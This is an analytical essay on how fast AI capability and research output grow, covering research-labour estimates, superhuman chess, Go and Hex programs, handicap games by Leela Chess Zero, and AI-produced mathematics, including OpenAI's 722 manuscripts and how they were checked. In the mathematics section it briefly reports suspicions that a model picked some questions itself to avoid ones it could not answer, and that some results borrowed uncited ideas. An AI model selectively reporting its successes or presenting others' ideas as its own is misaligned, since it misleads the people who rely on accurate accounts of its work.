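*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines such trends into an estimate of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. If human labour grows by 4% a year, AI labour is growing about 21-fold a year. If AI supplied 1% of all research labour at the start, the total would be 1.2 times as large after one year, 5.5 times after two and 94 times after three, so the first year would give little sign of the later growth.

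With growth that fast, a constant parallelisation penalty causes only a short delay. The paper expects AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Making progress ten times as fast would take ten times the research labour at a λ of 1, or 100 times at a λ of 0.5. In the example, AI would supply ten times the labour after about 2.2 years and 100 times after about three, so the penalty would delay the speedup by less than a year.

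There are two main objections to this estimate. The first is that it counts better models as if they were more labour. The growth in AI labour includes gains from bigger training runs, better training methods and improvements after training, which together are equivalent to multiplying training compute more than 30-fold a year. These gains may make each copy more able, let it run on less compute, or both, and converting them into a number of workers requires the exchange rate between quality and quantity that Tadepalli doubts. The second objection is that the trends are uncertain. The paper cites a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for the yearly growth factor in training compute for notable runs from 2022 to 2024.

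Trammell raises the other objection, that λ may not stay constant. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already billions of them. He argues that the available methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results limit how many researchers can work usefully at once. If a company's methods can make use of only 10,000 AI researchers, running a million adds nothing until the methods improve.

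He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could raise this limit a lot in one step, since copies can share code and results without years of training. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the methods improve. If they keep up with the growing AI workforce, the limit makes no difference. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If they improve more slowly than both, automating research might speed up growth once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

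Past data can't show which of these is most likely. Trammell thinks human research has usually run short of researchers before it ran short of ways to use them, so the limit has rarely had a visible effect. A λ estimated from human research teams could be accurate for thousands of researchers and far too high for billions. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring each group's progress over a fixed period. That would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

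## What happened where machines passed the best people

Machines have passed the best people in a few fields, where we can look at what the extra ability produced instead of extending human ability curves.

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. Chess programs passed the highest human rating in 2006. By July 2020 the best program's rating had risen by another 656 points, or about 47 a year, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound. Go programs improved even faster. Grace reports that AlphaGo's October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against its May version. That corresponds to a gain of about 363 Elo points in five months.

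But extra rating points soon added little to a program's expected score against humans. The Elo formula predicts that the best program of 2006 would score 53% against the highest-rated human player in history, a program rated 3300 would score 92%, and the best program of 2020 would score 98%. Another 400 points would add less than two percentage points. If output is measured by games won against people, the curve is steep just past the best person and almost flat 700 points later.

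Strong programs can still beat one another, but draws hide part of the improvement. Suppose the stronger of two programs wins 8% of their games, loses 2% and draws the rest. It wins four times as often as it loses, yet it scores only 53%, which corresponds to a lead of 21 rating points. Without the draws, the same ratio of wins to losses would correspond to a lead of 241 points. Ratings can therefore level off because the game allows so many draws, even while the better program's advantage in decisive games stays the same.

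The clearest measured effect of superhuman play outside the contests is that human Go players improved after 2016. It could change little else, because hardly any other work depends on winning board games.

### Strength and computing power in Hex

Chess ratings mix the effects of faster hardware with those of better programming. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones isolated the effect of computing power by training programs with the same method but different amounts of computation. The programs played Hex, a game without draws in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. They used the AlphaZero method, learning by playing against themselves and searching through possible continuations before each move.

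A program with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games, an advantage of about 120 rating points for each doubling. Jones compared this to a contest in which each player draws one random number for each unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with two draws beats a player with one two-thirds of the time.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute for AI in general is growing about tenfold a year. If it grew that fast for Hex programs, each year's program would be rated about 400 points above the previous year's and would beat it in ten games out of eleven. Ratings would rise in a straight line while effective compute rose exponentially.

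Jones also found that training and search can substitute for each other. A program trained ten times as much needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to be equally strong. This surprised him, because he had expected search to take much less compute than training. His explanation was that search has to improve the program's choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position the program might face. A developer with a slightly weaker system can therefore make up some of the difference by running it longer on the few problems that matter most.

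Strength changed smoothly with computing power, though Jones warned that this could be a property of Hex and its simple rules. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to his results and accurately predicted how strong a program would be with more search than the fitted cases had used. This extrapolation used results from machines, not people, and the data included a known ceiling because strength was measured as the distance from perfect play.

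The same Hex results can look like any of the curves from the first section. The odds of beating a fixed opponent rise in proportion to computing power, giving a straight line, but rise more and more steeply with rating, giving a convex curve. The share of games won against that opponent flattens as it nears 100%.

### Playing a piece down

The best programs already beat people almost every time, so it takes handicap games to show how large their advantage is. Leela Chess Zero's developers have made versions of the open-source chess program that start without a knight, a rook or a queen, and anyone can play them on the website Lichess. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides the king.

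Programs that were much stronger than people at ordinary chess didn't at first do well in handicap games. In 2020 the program Komodo played six games against the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights and lost five. Ordinary programs assume that the opponent will find the best reply, so when they start a knight down they rate every move as bad. The Leela developers therefore trained new versions against an opponent that makes human mistakes. According to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, the training opponent simulates a human grandmaster for the smaller handicaps and a weaker master for the queen handicap.

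The new versions did far better. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which the program, playing without a knight, won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, lost six and drew four of the ten fastest of his 14 games, and won one and drew three of the others. The developers took this as a sign that even strong players need more time. They then arranged eight slow games over three days against Joel Benjamin, who won two, lost one and drew five.

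| Program's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 94% of 9 games |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 80% of 10 games |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 83% of 18 games |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 44% of 8 games |
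| Queen, in exchange for a knight | Titled players | about 3 minutes | over 86% of 300 games |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the developers kept improving the program. Before the games against Caruana, they let it examine more positions per move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that after this change the program scored 137.5 out of 140 at the same speed against players with Lichess ratings between 2600 and 2800. The last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026). Those results were so lopsided that the organiser gave the human players more time.

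These games give a measure of how much material offsets an advantage in ability. In ordinary chess, a program rated 1,000 points above a grandmaster would score 99.7% on average, which is odds of more than 300 to 1. In the slow games against Benjamin, a program with roughly that advantage was about even with him when it started without a knight, which is worth 3 of the 39 points of starting material, or 8%. This comparison is rough, because it rests on only eight games and nobody has measured the odds version's rating in ordinary play against people. But it suggests that a modest advantage in resources can offset a very large one in ability, if the weaker player has time to think.

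Faster games also put the person at a disadvantage, because Leela always moves quickly, as *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out. By one rough estimate, a player needs an international rating of about 2350 to break even when the program starts without its queen and the person has about five minutes for the game. With one minute plus one second a move, they need about 2550. In a 40-move game, that cuts the person's time from about 300 seconds to 100, so a player with a third of the time needs a rating about 200 points higher.

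Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports a survey of games in which the program started without its queen. People broke even at a Lichess rating of 2767 when the program played white and moved first, and at 2607 when it played black. So moving first was worth 160 rating points to the program in these games.

Ability still has a ceiling in chess, because no program can win from every position. No player can defeat a king and queen with a lone king, and a person needs only a short lesson to learn to win with the king and queen.

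### From chess to war and business

People who beat the odds versions mostly do it by playing carefully and trading pieces. A side that starts with 39 points against 36 has 8% more material. If each side then loses 30 points, it has 9 against 6, or 50% more, and fewer pieces are left to cause surprises. A state with more weapons, or a company with more money, can often do something similar by choosing slow, simple plans that give a smarter rival few opportunities.

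Outside chess, though, the balance of resources can change during the contest. A more able company could earn enough to make up for a poor start, and a richer rival could keep spending while it was losing. The exchange rate in chess describes a single contest with fixed resources, so it leaves out any chance to build up an advantage over years.

Hidden information also affects how much greater ability helps. In chess, both players see the whole board, so the program's advantage comes entirely from calculation and from knowing how people go wrong. When each side has to guess what the other has, the more able side can also guess and deceive better. But some facts will be unknowable to both. If half of all contests depended on something neither side could know or influence, so that each had an even chance in those, a player who would otherwise win 98% of the time would win 74%.

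The Leela versions also had far more practice than most contests allow. They trained against a simulated person over a great many games, then improved again after playing real people. Nobody has a good simulation of a particular government at war, and a war can't restart after a mistake, so the chess results probably overstate how well a machine would do in a war. But a more able side in a war might find a kind of move that its opponent had never considered, whereas chess players know every rule in advance.

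### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is closer than chess to the work that forecasters care about, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that no person had solved. The best controlled evidence comes from problems posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

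Epoch AI tested five models and reported the results in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Four models solved nothing. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one with a counterexample for $218 and the other with a proof for $247.

Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, up from two in the original test. Computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000, more than ten times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original test.

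| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the problems every time, but its 172 attempts on most of the others all failed. If those attempts had averaged even a 2% chance of success, 172 straight failures would be unlikely. Copies of one system should produce this pattern when some problems are within its reach and others aren't. Extra attempts helped only with the few problems in between.

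The cheapest successful attempts, one for each of the five problems, cost about $1,600 in total, less than 1% of what Epoch AI spent. Nearly all the money went on attempts that failed. A system with the same skill at proofs that could tell in advance which problems it could solve would have been over a hundred times as productive per dollar, so judgement about what to work on could be worth more here than a larger budget.

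These scores understate the underlying mathematics because the systems had to use Lean. An OpenAI model earlier settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A system could find a proof within the budget and still run out of money while formalising it.

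Progress since September has been much faster than one would expect from Epoch AI's extra spending. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the test. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

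On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the published problems and a solution to special cases for another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on about 9%.

The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved, all the important zeros have a real part of 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a thin, narrowing sliver of that range. At least four other papers in the release use the result. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), a reprint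 of a New York Times article, quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, as saying that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics, for one of the proofs.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The zeta result was an exception. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours costs very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, including the failures would make the cost per success about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. Epoch AI's average for Astra was about $44,000.

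On these figures, a more able model achieved what extra spending on a weaker one could not. But the comparison is loose, because most of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were probably easier than Bloom's 68, Astra had to write every proof in Lean, and OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model chose some of the questions itself, because they were so specific. If it did, it could have avoided questions it couldn't answer.

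### Checking the proofs

Outside checking has found errors, but most of the results have survived so far. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

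He is most worried about the proofs without a Lean version. About 42% of the main results have one, which leaves around 216 that depend on written arguments. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a separate check of written arguments, in which OSVerify, an AI proof checker, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's reviewers had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after revision.

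Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript assumes a two-dimensional object and the Lean version omits that condition, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that its Lean proof also differs from the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

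Other AI systems can help with the checking, but they aren't reliable yet. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture and OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and the coding system Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

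This makes checking the step that limits mathematical output. If an expert needed two weeks for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take one person about 30 years. Some papers are also hard to follow. Infobae reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Mathematicians want proofs partly because they learn methods from them, so a correct proof that nobody understands is less useful to them than one they can build on.

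There are already signs that other people can use some of this work. Quanta Magazine reports that one earlier AI proof applied a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully used on the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. But Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so part of what looked like the model's own contribution came from people.

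The number of solved problems rose steeply as models improved, which fits the convex curve better than the flattening one. But the data cover only a few months, and nobody has a measure of the models' ability that is independent of the problems they solve. The same rise would occur if ability rose steadily and many problems happened to lie just above the earlier models' level.

### A fast task and a slower whole

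Superhuman results could matter most in AI research, where they could speed up the arrival of better systems. Anthropic has tested how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The improved code ran about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Yet in its September 2026 system card, which describes the tests of a new model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its overall rate of AI progress.

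The two findings are compatible because one task is only a small part of research. AI could speed up that part of a project and leave the rest as slow as before.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that part is 3 times as fast | Whole project if that part is 52 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 times as fast | 1.11 times as fast |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 |
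| 80% | 2.14 | 4.64 |

If AI speeds up 20% of the work, raising that speedup from 3 times to 52 times makes the whole project only 8% faster. To double the overall rate, AI would have to speed up just over half of the work by a factor of 52.

The table is probably still too generous, because 52 is the speedup in the code, not in a researcher's work. The code in a test also probably has more room for improvement than the code a company uses for its largest models, which engineers have already spent months making efficient. A program can score this task by timing the code, but much of research is deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean.

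All these figures come from Anthropic, which chose the task, ran the test and judged its own overall pace. A doubling is also a coarse threshold, since progress 1.8 times as fast as before would fall short of it but still be a very large change.

The overall pace could pick up late, as in the example where a system's last weak skill improves. With a 52-fold speed-up, raising the share of the work that is sped up from 10% to 20% makes the whole project 12% faster, but raising it from 50% to 80% makes the project 2.4 times as fast.
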